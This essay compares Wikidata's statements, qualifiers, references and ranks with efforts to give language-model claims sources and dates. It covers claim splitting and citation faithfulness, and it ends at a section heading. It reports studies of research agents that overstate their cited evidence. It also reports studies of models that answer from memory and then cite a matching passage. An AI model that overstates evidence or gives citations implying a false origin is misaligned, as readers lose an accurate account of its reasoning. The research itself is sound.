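# Giving a language model's factual claims sources and dates: what Wikidata's statement format offers and where the comparison fails

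## How Wikidata records a fact, and the argument for copying it

Wikidata is a free, multilingual database of facts that anyone may edit or reuse. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, hosts it, and volunteers write its contents, partly by hand and partly through automated programs. It opened in October 2012, mainly to supply Wikipedia's language editions with shared data, such as the populations and dates in the summary boxes beside articles. Google's search and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa have since come to use it too, as Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues note in *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (2021). *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) counts 1,624,567,397 statements in the database as of 1 January 2025.

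Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also supply facts on a very large scale, but in sentences. A sentence such as "Peoria, Arizona, has about 191,000 inhabitants" doesn't show where the figure came from or when it was true. Wikidata's designers faced the same two problems and addressed them by giving each recorded fact its own fields for a source and a date. Whether the builders of language models could borrow that format depends on how it works and on the assumptions behind it.

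### One statement, part by part

Each thing that Wikidata describes has a page of its own, an "item", with an identifying number that begins with Q. Marie Curie is Q7186. The facts about her sit on that page as separate statements. Falquet and Aljalbout, who study the format at the University of Geneva, use the population of Peoria as one of their examples and write the statement like this:

(Peoria, population, 190985) [point in time: 1 April 2020, …]

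"Population" is the property. Wikidata's editors maintain the catalogue of properties through open discussion, and each property has a data type, so "population" accepts only a number. The value is 190,985. The pair in square brackets is a qualifier, which is another property with its own value. It applies to the statement rather than the city, so it gives the date of the population figure. A statement can have any number of qualifiers, and about 20% of Wikidata's statements have at least one.

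The last two parts of the record are a reference, which identifies the source, and a rank, which places the statement in relation to others with the same property. The table's entries for these two parts illustrate the form.

| Part | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Peoria (the city in Arizona) | What the statement is about |
| Property | population | Which attribute |
| Value | 190,985 | The figure itself |
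| Qualifier | point in time: 1 April 2020 | When the figure held |
| Reference | stated in: 2020 United States census; reference URL: the address of a census page; retrieved: the day an editor consulted it | Where the figure comes from |
| Rank | normal | Standing among the population figures for Peoria |

A reference is a set of property-value pairs. "Stated in" points to a source that has its own Wikidata item, such as a book or a database, and "reference URL" gives a web address. Under the 2016 version of Wikidata's *Help:Sources* page, editors citing a web page should add its date of publication or, if it has none, the date they retrieved the data. *Wikidata Data Model*, by Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, examines an actual Wikidata statement, that Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Its qualifiers give the date of the award, the other winners and the prize money. Its first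 reference gives a web address, the publisher, the language and title of the page, and the date of retrieval. The format thus records the date of the award separately from the date an editor visited the website.

A single reference can also support more than one statement. In an example from Amaral and colleagues, the painter Diego Velázquez's birth and death dates share one reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary.

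### Why a bare triple has no room for a date

Many databases of this kind store a fact as a triple of subject, property and value. The Resource Description Framework, a standard for publishing data on the web, works this way. The triple (Peoria, population, 190985) is compact and easy to search, but it has no place for a source or a date.

Adding another triple for the year does not attach the year to the figure it dates. GPTKB, a database that researchers filled by questioning one of OpenAI's GPT models, has such a triple in its entry for *Peoria, Arizona, United States*. One line gives the population, 190985, and another, "populationAsOf", gives the year, 2020. Both are correct, but the year is recorded as a property of the city, like the mayor and the time zone, and only the wording of the label connects it to the population. If somebody added the 2010 figure, which City Population's page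 on *Peoria* gives as 154,069, together with its year, the entry would contain two populations and two years, with no record of which goes with which. The entry also has no place for a source.

The more thorough repair is to make the fact itself something other data can point to. Peoria then links to an intermediate node that stands for the statement, and that node links to the value (190,985), the date, the reference and the rank. Computer scientists call this reification. Falquet and Aljalbout observe that in a plain triple format every such device adds complexity that the database's users have to manage, whereas Wikidata builds in the extra layer and shows an editor one record with several fields.

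According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* page, its query service stores each fact with its qualifiers and references, but still also stores the best-ranked values as bare triples, without either. The shortest query for the population of Canada uses the bare triple and returns a number with no date or source. People who build on Wikidata can also lose the date. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses test questions made from Wikidata's population records, such as "What is the population of Akhisar?", that don't specify a year. The format therefore lets people keep a source and a date with a fact, but it can't ensure that those who reuse the fact will keep them.

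### A database of what sources report

These fields reflect an unusual idea of a database, as a record of what sources claim. Some months before the launch, *Wikidata* (Vrandečić, 2012) announced a "secondary database" which "instead of containing facts" would "contain references for facts", and which would deliberately hold inconsistent and contradictory entries. Denny Vrandečić directed the project at Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops the software. Wikidata's help page on statements, *Help:Statements*, uses the population of Germany as an example. Wikidata records only what that population is according to a particular source, such as *The World Factbook*. On a strict reading, the record for Peoria therefore means "according to the census, Peoria had 190,985 inhabitants on 1 April 2020", and it would be correct even if the census takers had miscounted.

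Vrandečić gave his reasons in an essay on Wikimedia Deutschland's blog. He wrote that people expect a database to return the one true answer, and that structured data lacks the nuance of prose. A field that takes only yes or no can't explain the dispute over Kosovo's statehood the way an encyclopedia article can. But if every entry is an attributed report, the database can include both a yes and a no, each with its source.

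Sources also disagree about facts that have nothing to do with politics. For the same city on the same day, City Population gives 190,991 inhabitants where the statement in Wikidata has 190,985, because the site uses figures that statisticians later rebased. The U.S. Census Bureau's own figures for Tempe, another city in Arizona, differ by more. For 1 April 2020, it publishes a census count of 180,587 and two later starting points for its annual estimates, 184,208 and 184,210. The gap between the count and the later figures is about 2%, but none of the three need be a mistake, since they measure slightly different things. Wikidata can keep all three, with qualifiers and references to tell them apart, whereas a database with a single field for population would have to discard two.

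According to Amaral and colleagues, this approach shifts debate among Wikidata's editors from whether a claim is true to whether its sources are relevant and reliable. That probably makes some disagreements easier to settle, but it leaves a practical difficulty for anyone who wants a single number.

Wikidata handles that difficulty with ranks. Every statement starts at normal rank, which implies no judgement of its accuracy. Editors may raise a statement to preferred rank if it is the most current or best represents a consensus, and may mark it as deprecated if they know it to be wrong. A simple query returns the preferred values, or the normal ones if none are preferred. Deprecated values appear only on request. An old figure that was correct for its time should not be deprecated. If editors followed Wikidata's help page on ranking, they would leave Peoria's 2010 population at normal rank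 with its date and give preferred rank to the newest good figure.

A "preferred" rank can mean that a value is the latest or that it is the most widely accepted. These are usually the same value for a city's population but may differ for a river's length, where the help page recommends preferring the result of the most common or most scientifically valid method, regardless of when the measurement was taken. Editors can add a qualifier that gives the reason for the rank.

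Wikidata can keep a value that everybody agrees is wrong and mark it as deprecated. *Wikibase and Wikidata*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, cites the two dates of death that Wikidata held for the novelist Honoré de Balzac, 18 and 19 August 1850. Editors had deprecated the 19th as incorrect. If they had deleted it, the next person to find that date in a book might well have entered it again. The deprecated statement prevents this and records that a source gives the wrong date.

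A reference shows where a value comes from, but even a reputable source can be mistaken. A rank expresses the editors' collective judgment of the value. Editors discuss their disagreements on the item's discussion page, and the help page warns them not to use ranks to push their own views.

### Which statements need a reference

Given all this, one would expect every statement to need a reference. Most do, but Wikidata's help page on sources makes three exceptions:

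- common knowledge that nobody disputes, such as that Earth is a terrestrial planet;
- statements that already lead to an outside record where anyone can check them, such as the number under which the German National Library catalogues *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*;
- cases in which the subject is its own source, as *The Hunger Games* is for the name of its author.

According to the same page, the common note that a value was "imported from" Wikipedia does not count as a source, and editors should find the publication that the Wikipedia article relied on.

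Wikidata's verifiability policy, still a proposal in August 2026, is stricter in its summary. Every statement must have a source, and editors will remove those without one. Further down, however, the policy accepts the same exceptions. For some properties, such as "award received", the software flags statements that have no reference, as Odell and colleagues show. Researchers have measured how far practice follows the rules.

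### How a language model differs

A language model has no records of this kind. It produces text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Facts get into that text in two ways.

One route is parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. The weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Many documents affect the same weights, and training does not store the figure 190,985 with a list of the pages that contained it. The GPTKB entry for Peoria illustrates the result, since it has the right number and even the right year but no source. The other route is retrieval, in which the system around the model searches the web or some collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the model's input.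 Each passage has an address and often a date, so a source is available. But the answer may mix the passages with parametric knowledge, and nothing in the way a model generates text ties a given number to a given passage. Neither route attaches a source to each fact by default. When citations do appear, it is because developers have trained or instructed the model to write them, or have added other software that supplies them.

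### The argument for copying the format

The case for taking Wikidata as a pattern seems natural enough. Its editors attach a source and a date to single facts on an enormous scale, and a model's answers consist largely of facts that lack both. It helps to have the reasoning in explicit steps, because the steps are of unequal strength. "Claim" here means one checkable assertion in a model's text, the counterpart of a statement in Wikidata. (Wikidata's own manuals use the word differently, for a statement without its references and rank.)

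1. A model's text can be divided into claims to which a source and a date can attach.
2. Each claim can be tied to a source that supports it.
3. Each claim can be dated.
4. A reader who has the source and the date can judge the claim.

If a model gave a source and a date for each of its claims, readers could judge them much as Wikidata users can judge its statements.

Each of the first three premises is based on one feature of Wikidata: the separate statement, the reference, and the qualifier that holds a date. These premises are claims about what engineers can build. Premises 2 and 3 depend on premise 1 because a source or a date must be attached to a specific statement. In premise 2, "supports" only means that the source contains the same claim. The source may be wrong, and the model may have drawn the claim from other material.

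Most of the conclusion's value depends on premise 4, because labels that do not help readers judge a claim would be of little use, however accurately a model attached them. The premise assumes that the source is sound, that the reader can get at it, and that sources which agree are independent, meaning that none took the fact from another or from a common source. Peoria Economic Development's *Community Profile* gives the city 191,000 inhabitants in 2020 and City Population gives it 190,991, but both figures come from the census, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

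The argument includes no equivalent of Wikidata's rank. If Wikidata lists three populations for one city, its editors may already have marked one of them as preferred. The reader in premise 4 has only the source and the date to judge by. In his essay for Wikimedia Deutschland, Vrandečić similarly wrote that Wikidata's own readers would have to decide which sources to trust, and he expected researchers to spend years working out how they should do it.

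## What counts as one claim

Wikidata's statements are already separate. A language model produces paragraphs, so a person or a program must first find the claims in them. Premise 1 of the argument assumes that this is possible.

Researchers already routinely split a model's text into small claims, though their purpose is to count how many are true. For *FActScore* (2023), which set the pattern, Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three systems for short biographies and paid freelancers to break each one into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

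Newer models put just as many claims into each sentence. Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found about five claims per sentence across five models. When a grading program compared biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Wikipedia, it passed 73% of the individual claims but only 46% of the sentences. A reader who sees a citation at the end of a five-claim sentence has to guess which claims it covers.

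### Splitting a sentence and repairing the pieces

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) use the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 "and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Their program splits the sentence at "and" into two claims, the second beginning "He received". A reader who sees only the second claim cannot tell who "he" is, so the program replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. Researchers call this decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that it can be understood without the surrounding text.

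Turning a text into separate claims takes more than replacing pronouns. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model for all five steps of its procedure. The model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison, adds assumed background, and checks that each resulting claim is concrete enough to verify.

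Even a full name may not be enough to identify a person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about different men of that name. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it, so the paragraph scores 100% by the FActScore method, yet it describes no real person. Wikidata avoids this problem by giving each person an item with its own number, and a model's claims would need some equivalent.

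It is also unclear where the splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence divides naturally into one claim for each state, but the idea of an atomic fact allows further division, down to "California exists". Wikidata's editors settle this by convention, using a catalogue of properties that determines what a single statement about a state can record, but prose has no such catalogue.

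### How often the pieces come out wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft Research, ran four splitting methods on 396 answers from the company's Copilot assistant. They judged whether each claim followed from the original text (entailment), whether the claims together captured everything checkable in the text (coverage), and whether each claim included the context it needed.

Depending on the method, between 89% and 99% of extracted claims were entailed by their source. But VeriScore, the method with the highest entailment rate, also missed 44% of the checkable content. Claimify, the paper's own method, did nearly as well on entailment and missed 12%. Content that no extracted claim captures would never receive a source or a date, so an omission is as bad as a distortion here.

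More recent results are better still. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used two large models to judge the claims its system extracted from biographies and from longer answers on subjects such as virology. They judged that at least 98% of the claims followed from the text and that 94% to 98% could be understood on their own. The figure is lower in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which used atomic facts that people had written for 635 sentences as its reference. Its best configuration scored 81.8 out of 100, but the score depends on shared words, so it also penalises harmless paraphrase.

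It is harder to tell whether a claim that looks complete really is. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The sentence "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing healthcare regulation and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

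They therefore tested for missing context by its effects on fact-checking. For each claim they generated a second version with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both, and compared the verdicts. About a fifth of the claims failed this test, whichever method had produced them. For 12% to 14% of claims, the added context reversed the verdict. For another 7% to 10%, both versions were judged to be supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

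That smaller group matters most to anyone who wants to attach sources. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", someone could cite a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. That page would support the shortened claim but be unrelated to what the model wrote.

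### One sentence, cut three ways

Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a model had written "probably has" instead of "has", the sentence would contain a date, a geographic restriction and a hedge, and carelessly splitting it into separate claims could lose any of them.

Without the date, the figure is no longer tied to a year, and the next count will appear to contradict it. Without the restriction of place, the claim also covers Martinique, Réunion and the other overseas departments, so the number is too low. Without "probably", an estimate becomes a plain assertion, so the model would seem more confident than it was, and a source with a slightly different figure would count against it more than it should.

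RefChecker and VeriScore handle the original sentence differently. RefChecker, which produces only triples, extracts (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and adds further triples to say that this population belongs to 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. This records the limits, but the first triple can still be read alone as a claim without them, much as in the GPTKB entry for Peoria. VeriScore keeps everything in one sentence, which preserves the meaning but gives the whole claim a single verdict, so a correct figure is rejected if the year is wrong.

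TriQua borrows Wikidata's solution, a triple with qualifiers for the year and the exclusion. It keeps a hedge inside the relation ("probably has population of"), whereas Wikidata would put it in a qualifier. A checker compares the claim with evidence and gives credit for each part separately. This seems generous when the qualifier is a date, because "France has a population of 64.5 million" is neither right nor wrong without a year. Scoring the parts separately still helps locate an error.

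### What Wikidata's qualifiers show about cutting

Wikidata's editors have spent years deciding which details belong inside a statement, and their choices are a rough guide to what a splitter must keep. The computer scientist Peter Patel-Schneider earlier divided qualifiers into contextual ones, which restrict where or when a statement holds, and additional ones, which only add information. Falquet and Aljalbout examined the 300 most important qualifiers, ranked by how often editors use them and how wide a range of properties they use them with. They found that removing some qualifiers changes a statement's meaning even though those qualifiers don't restrict its context, so they sorted the 300 into four classes instead of two.

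| Class | Example from Wikidata | Effect of removing the qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Context | IBM's official website is its German address [in German jurisdiction] | The German address becomes the official one everywhere |
| Epistemic | Constantine of Preslav created the Cyrillic script [hypothesis] | A hypothesis becomes an assertion |
| Structural | A substance boils at a certain temperature [under a certain pressure] | Half of a two-part value is missing |
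| Additional | Jimmy Carter held the office of US president [39th in the series] | The statement is still true but tells the reader less |

A splitter can safely cut part of a claim if the shorter claim follows from the longer one, which is the entailment criterion again. If Carter was the 39th president, then he was president, so the splitter can drop the number. But "Constantine of Preslav may have created the Cyrillic script" does not imply that he did, so the splitter must keep "may have". It must also keep the date in a claim about a population on 1 April 2020, because the population may differ at other times.

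The classes are a less reliable guide than this test. Falquet and Aljalbout count "criterion used" among the additional qualifiers, and one of their examples is that a place called Řepka had 13 houses in 1980, counting only permanently inhabited houses. Without the criterion, the claim is that Řepka had 13 houses in all, which may well be false. Conversely, a population figure needs a date, but the claim that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize is true without the year. A splitter would have to apply the test to each claim rather than work from a list of qualifiers.

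About a fifth of Wikidata's statements have a qualifier, and Falquet and Aljalbout found that context qualifiers account for less than 10% of all qualifier uses. They take this as evidence against Patel-Schneider's view that many uses, perhaps most, restrict the context. It would also suggest that a model could drop most qualifiers without harm.

But the totals mainly reflect what people have loaded into Wikidata in bulk. Falquet and Aljalbout count 332 million qualified statements, and some 180 million of them record an author's position in a work's list of authors. Time qualifiers are used with a far wider range of properties. They score 106 on average on the researchers' diversity measure, as if each were spread evenly over 106 properties, while qualifiers that complete a two-part value score below 8.

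Claims in model prose also seem to need qualifiers more often than Wikidata statements do. Liu and colleagues' system attached at least one qualifier to 44% of the claims it took from biographies and to 39% of those from longer answers. Some of these qualifiers were unnecessary, such as a note that Genoa is an Italian football club. The share of claims that need a qualifier is therefore lower, but probably still higher than Wikidata's figures imply.

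### Qualifications lost before any splitting

Even a perfect splitter can only preserve what the model wrote, and the model may already have overstated its evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied this problem in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, which examines systems that search many documents and write a report with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support among them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

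To measure this, they extracted the main conclusions from each report and searched the documents it cited. One program looked for passages supporting a conclusion and another for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then compared the conclusion with the combined evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The results for the largest set, with 404 to 445 claims per system, were as follows.

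| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

A conclusion can overreach without dropping a qualifier, so these figures are not counts of deleted qualifiers. The boundary at 3 is also uncertain. One human annotator scored the same claims as the judging model and agreed on 62% of those the model had placed at 3 or above. Two human annotators gave identical scores to only 58% of claims, although their scores were almost always within a point of each other. The differences between systems are large enough that a good deal of such noise would not erase them.

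Claims often omit the conditions under which a result holds, which Wikidata would record in a context qualifier. For example, one report stated that models built on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning their training examples too closely to do well on new ones). The cited documents showed these advantages only for some image models in particular comparisons, and also showed that such models can overfit more when data are scarce.

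This happens partly because the systems seldom read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%; otherwise they worked from search results. When the researchers supplied the full documents and instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence, the share of claims at 3 or above fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much. A field for qualifiers would probably help as the instructions did, by prompting the model to state a limit, but it would not help if the model had never seen that limit.

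### Claims that fit the format badly

The evidence for premise 1 comes largely from text that suits it. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and seldom open to dispute. In defining their score, they assume that all atomic facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biographies may favour a structured format like theirs. The share of RefChecker's plain triples that followed from the text dropped from 99% to between 91% and 93% on the longer and more abstract answers.

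Even a simple comparison such as "This book includes more code examples" is incomplete without the other book, which Liu and colleagues add with the qualifier "compared to". Technical comparisons need more detail. In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break a quantum computing paper into triples, including the claim that the paper's method outperforms a standard solver by up to 80 times. The 80-fold gain was a single outlier, and the typical gain was five to seven times. The solver had run on a single processor thread, and the quantum timing left out about two seconds of preparation, roughly as long as the longest run reported. A triple with "outperforms" in the middle names only the two methods. Qualifiers could hold the rest, but only if someone knows which conditions to record.

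Splitting a causal claim can lose the link between cause and effect. *CREDENCE* treats a subordinate clause as a sign that a claim is not yet atomic, so "the plant closed because demand fell" becomes two claims, that the plant closed and that demand fell. Each could have an excellent source without either source showing that the fall in demand caused the closure. Wikidata has qualifiers for causes, such as the "end cause" of a marriage, and Falquet and Aljalbout class them as additional, since the marriage ended whatever the cause. But the purpose of an explanation is to give the cause, so a splitter should not treat it as optional there.

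A negation keeps its meaning when a sentence is split into separate claims if "not" stays with the verb, as Liu and colleagues require. But it is harder to source. One biography in the FActScore study listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. The evidence against this was that Wikipedia's page on Faye doesn't mention the film and its page on the film doesn't mention her. If a model wrote that Faye was *not* in *Cleopatra*, it would have no passage to cite, only these two omissions, which are evidence only if the pages would have mentioned her role had she played one.

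Generalisations raise a similar problem. A Wikidata statement normally concerns one item, such as a city or a person, whereas "large cities usually grow faster than small ones" concerns an open-ended class and allows exceptions. A short list of cities can't establish that claim, though a study of many cities might. The study's period, region and method would then limit the claim, and the research systems tended to leave out these details.

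Finally, a conclusion that draws on several sources can be unsupported even when each of its parts is supported. Singha Roy and colleagues found a report claiming that three techniques for speeding up a model, used together, keep it fast at any size. Each technique had evidence in its favour, but no source had tested the combination. If a splitter divided the conclusion into three claims, one for each technique, all three would pass and the check would miss the unsupported claim about the combination.

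One option is to leave difficult sentences whole. Liu and colleagues found that, for short claims supplied with their evidence, checking the original sentence worked better than splitting it, by less than one point out of 100 with one model and by four with another. This was partly because a single doubtful fragment could cause an otherwise good claim to be rejected. Leaving claims whole can cause the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker given an undivided compound claim often accepted it when the evidence supported only part of it.

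### Letting a conclusion cite its premises

A better defense of the format is that a complex claim could cite the simpler claims it depends on, rather than needing a source of its own. Each of those simpler claims could have its own source and date.

Some claims can be fully supported by citing the facts they follow from. "In April 2020 Peoria had more inhabitants than Tempe" follows from the two census counts, 190,985 and 180,587. A model that displayed both counts with their references would give the reader everything needed to check the comparison, even if no page had ever made it. The same goes for sums, differences and durations, and for any other conclusion that follows strictly from its premises.

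Most interesting conclusions do not follow strictly from their premises, so a list of premises leaves out the step that connects them to the conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this step the warrant, the principle that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim. For the three speed techniques, the missing warrant is that their benefits add up. That is itself a claim, so the format could require a source for it and expose the gap. This is an advantage, but it depends on the model identifying its own unstated assumption.

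A list of premises also can't show what was left out. A report might cite four true findings in favour of a treatment and omit two against it, and each cited finding would still appear to support the conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues had to build a separate program to search for contrary evidence, because checking a report's citations for a claim would never have found it.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that goes some way towards showing readers such omissions. It breaks both a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into claims and evidence, then marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out. In a test, 26 researchers used it to edit text that a model had written. They trusted the model less with the detailed display than with ordinary citations, but they did not make more changes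 to its text. Several found the extra information useful but the screen too cluttered, which is foreseeable when a sentence contains five claims and each has something attached to it.

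## What a citation says about a claim

Splitting a text well leaves a list of claims that each need a source. According to premise 2, a system can tie each of them to a source that supports it. That is less than many readers take a citation to mean. If a model writes that Peoria had 190,985 inhabitants in April 2020 and links to a census page, a reader might infer four different things:

- support: the page gives this figure;
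- origin: the model took the figure from this page;
- authority: the Census Bureau deserves belief on questions of population;
- credit: the people who did the counting deserve acknowledgement.

All four could be true of the census page, but any one can be false while the others are true. Premise 2 requires only the first, which is also the one researchers have measured most often.

### The "according to" test

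Much of that work builds on the definition of "attributable to identified sources" in Google's *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The system must supply a sentence s together with P, one or more passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. Readers must be able to understand s on its own once they know t, the time it refers to as "now". Then s, read as of time t, is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

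Their main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The first step, the decontextualisation described earlier, is to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The second is to compare that sentence with the passage, a few lines from Wikipedia that give his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. Most readers would accept that, according to this passage, he was 25. The passage doesn't mention his age, so support includes what a reader can easily work out as well as what the source states.

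The time t matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The same passage dates his death to 29 November 2001, so it supports the sentence in 2021 but would not have in 2010.

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that "an ordinary reader" is a loose standard. In one of their harder examples, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the passage gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the cinema versions. Two careful people could disagree about whether the passage supports the claim.

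The test closely resembles the strict reading of a Wikidata statement, which treats the statement as a report of what its source says. It also shares that reading's limit, because Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a claim is true and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

Claims that pass the test can also mislead a reader who compares them. *Beyond source attribution* (Kozha, 2026) describes a database of claims that a language model extracted from studies of Chinese dialects. One field gives the number of tones in a dialect. Some sources count categories of tone and others count pitch values, so two correctly quoted numbers can differ without contradicting each other. The populations of Tempe in the first section raise the same difficulty. A citation for each number confirms that a source gives it, but the reader also needs to know what was counted.

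### Supported by a poor source

A source can support a claim without being authoritative. Suppose a quiz website gives 19 August 1850 as the date of Balzac's death, and a model repeats the date with a link to the site. The claim is attributable, because "According to the quiz website, Balzac died on 19 August 1850" is true. But that is the date Wikidata's editors marked as deprecated.

The model's answer has no such mark. Its link to the quiz site looks just like a link to a scholarly biography, so the reader has to recognise the difference.

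### Supported, but written from memory

A cited page can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. The GPTKB entry for Peoria shows that at least one model could produce the figure 190,985 without looking it up. Suppose such a model writes the figure from memory, then searches its results for a page that contains it and links to the census. The census page supports the claim, and a careful person would have chosen it, but the model did not get the figure there.

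A reader who opens the link will find the right number even if the model didn't get it there, and Wikidata's practice suggests that the origin often doesn't matter. An editor may know a fact by heart and then find a book that confirms it, and the reference is no worse for that. Wikidata records origin separately, as "imported from", which doesn't count as a source according to its help page.

Still, a model that starts from a remembered figure will tend to look for a page that matches it, and may pass over one with a newer or better figure. If the census page later changed, the model would go on giving the old number. The link therefore doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence in the sources.

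Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct, the system retrieved the document, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. They suggest that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

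To look for post-rationalisation, they used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. They gave the model real questions people had typed into Google, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they copied a short cited phrase, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no useful information to an unrelated passage, so a model that relied on the content of its sources should not cite that passage.

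Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

The last figure is doubtful because the model might have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and added the missing comparison, a run without the planted words. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, a loose count suggested that the model followed the planted words 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited those passages 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had selected only passages it already cited.

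The result for relevant but uncited passages held up better. Khan and Bhuyan found that adding four words to such a passage moved the citation to it in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available. The two studies differ in model, prompt and way of counting, so the drop from 57% to 15% or less is not evidence of progress.

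Khan and Bhuyan point out that once the words are in the passage, a model instructed to answer from its passages might instead be following that instruction when it cites the passage. The experiment shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it is weaker evidence that the model wrote the answer from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test for memory more directly. They find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model now gives the false value, it relied on the passages, but if it repeats the original, it relied on memory, because the original is no longer in anything it was given.

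Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, at 14 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model also answered from memory more often when the false year was less plausible, in 8.5% of cases when the year was two to five years off and in 17.6% when it was more than a century off. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a reader could not have told them apart by looking for missing citations.

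This test shows only that the model would have given the same answer whatever the passage contained. With the original passage, the model's memory matched the source, so both may have contributed and the answer may have no single origin.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers the model gave from memory, using software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with what it has written. That would defeat any support checker in ordinary use, where the passage does contain the remembered value. In their test, however, the altered passages contradicted the remembered value, which a good checker should have detected, so the failure was partly due to the checker itself.

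In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, which included the year in the passage, the year it had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed to be wrong. Wikidata would similarly keep both values, each with its own provenance.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) also found some evidence inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, they gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. This depended a lot on whether the same name, here "Uganda", occurred in both the document and the question. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing and answering seem to be parallel processes,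 at least for one-fact questions in this one small model.

### Credit, and why "according to Wikidata" is too broad

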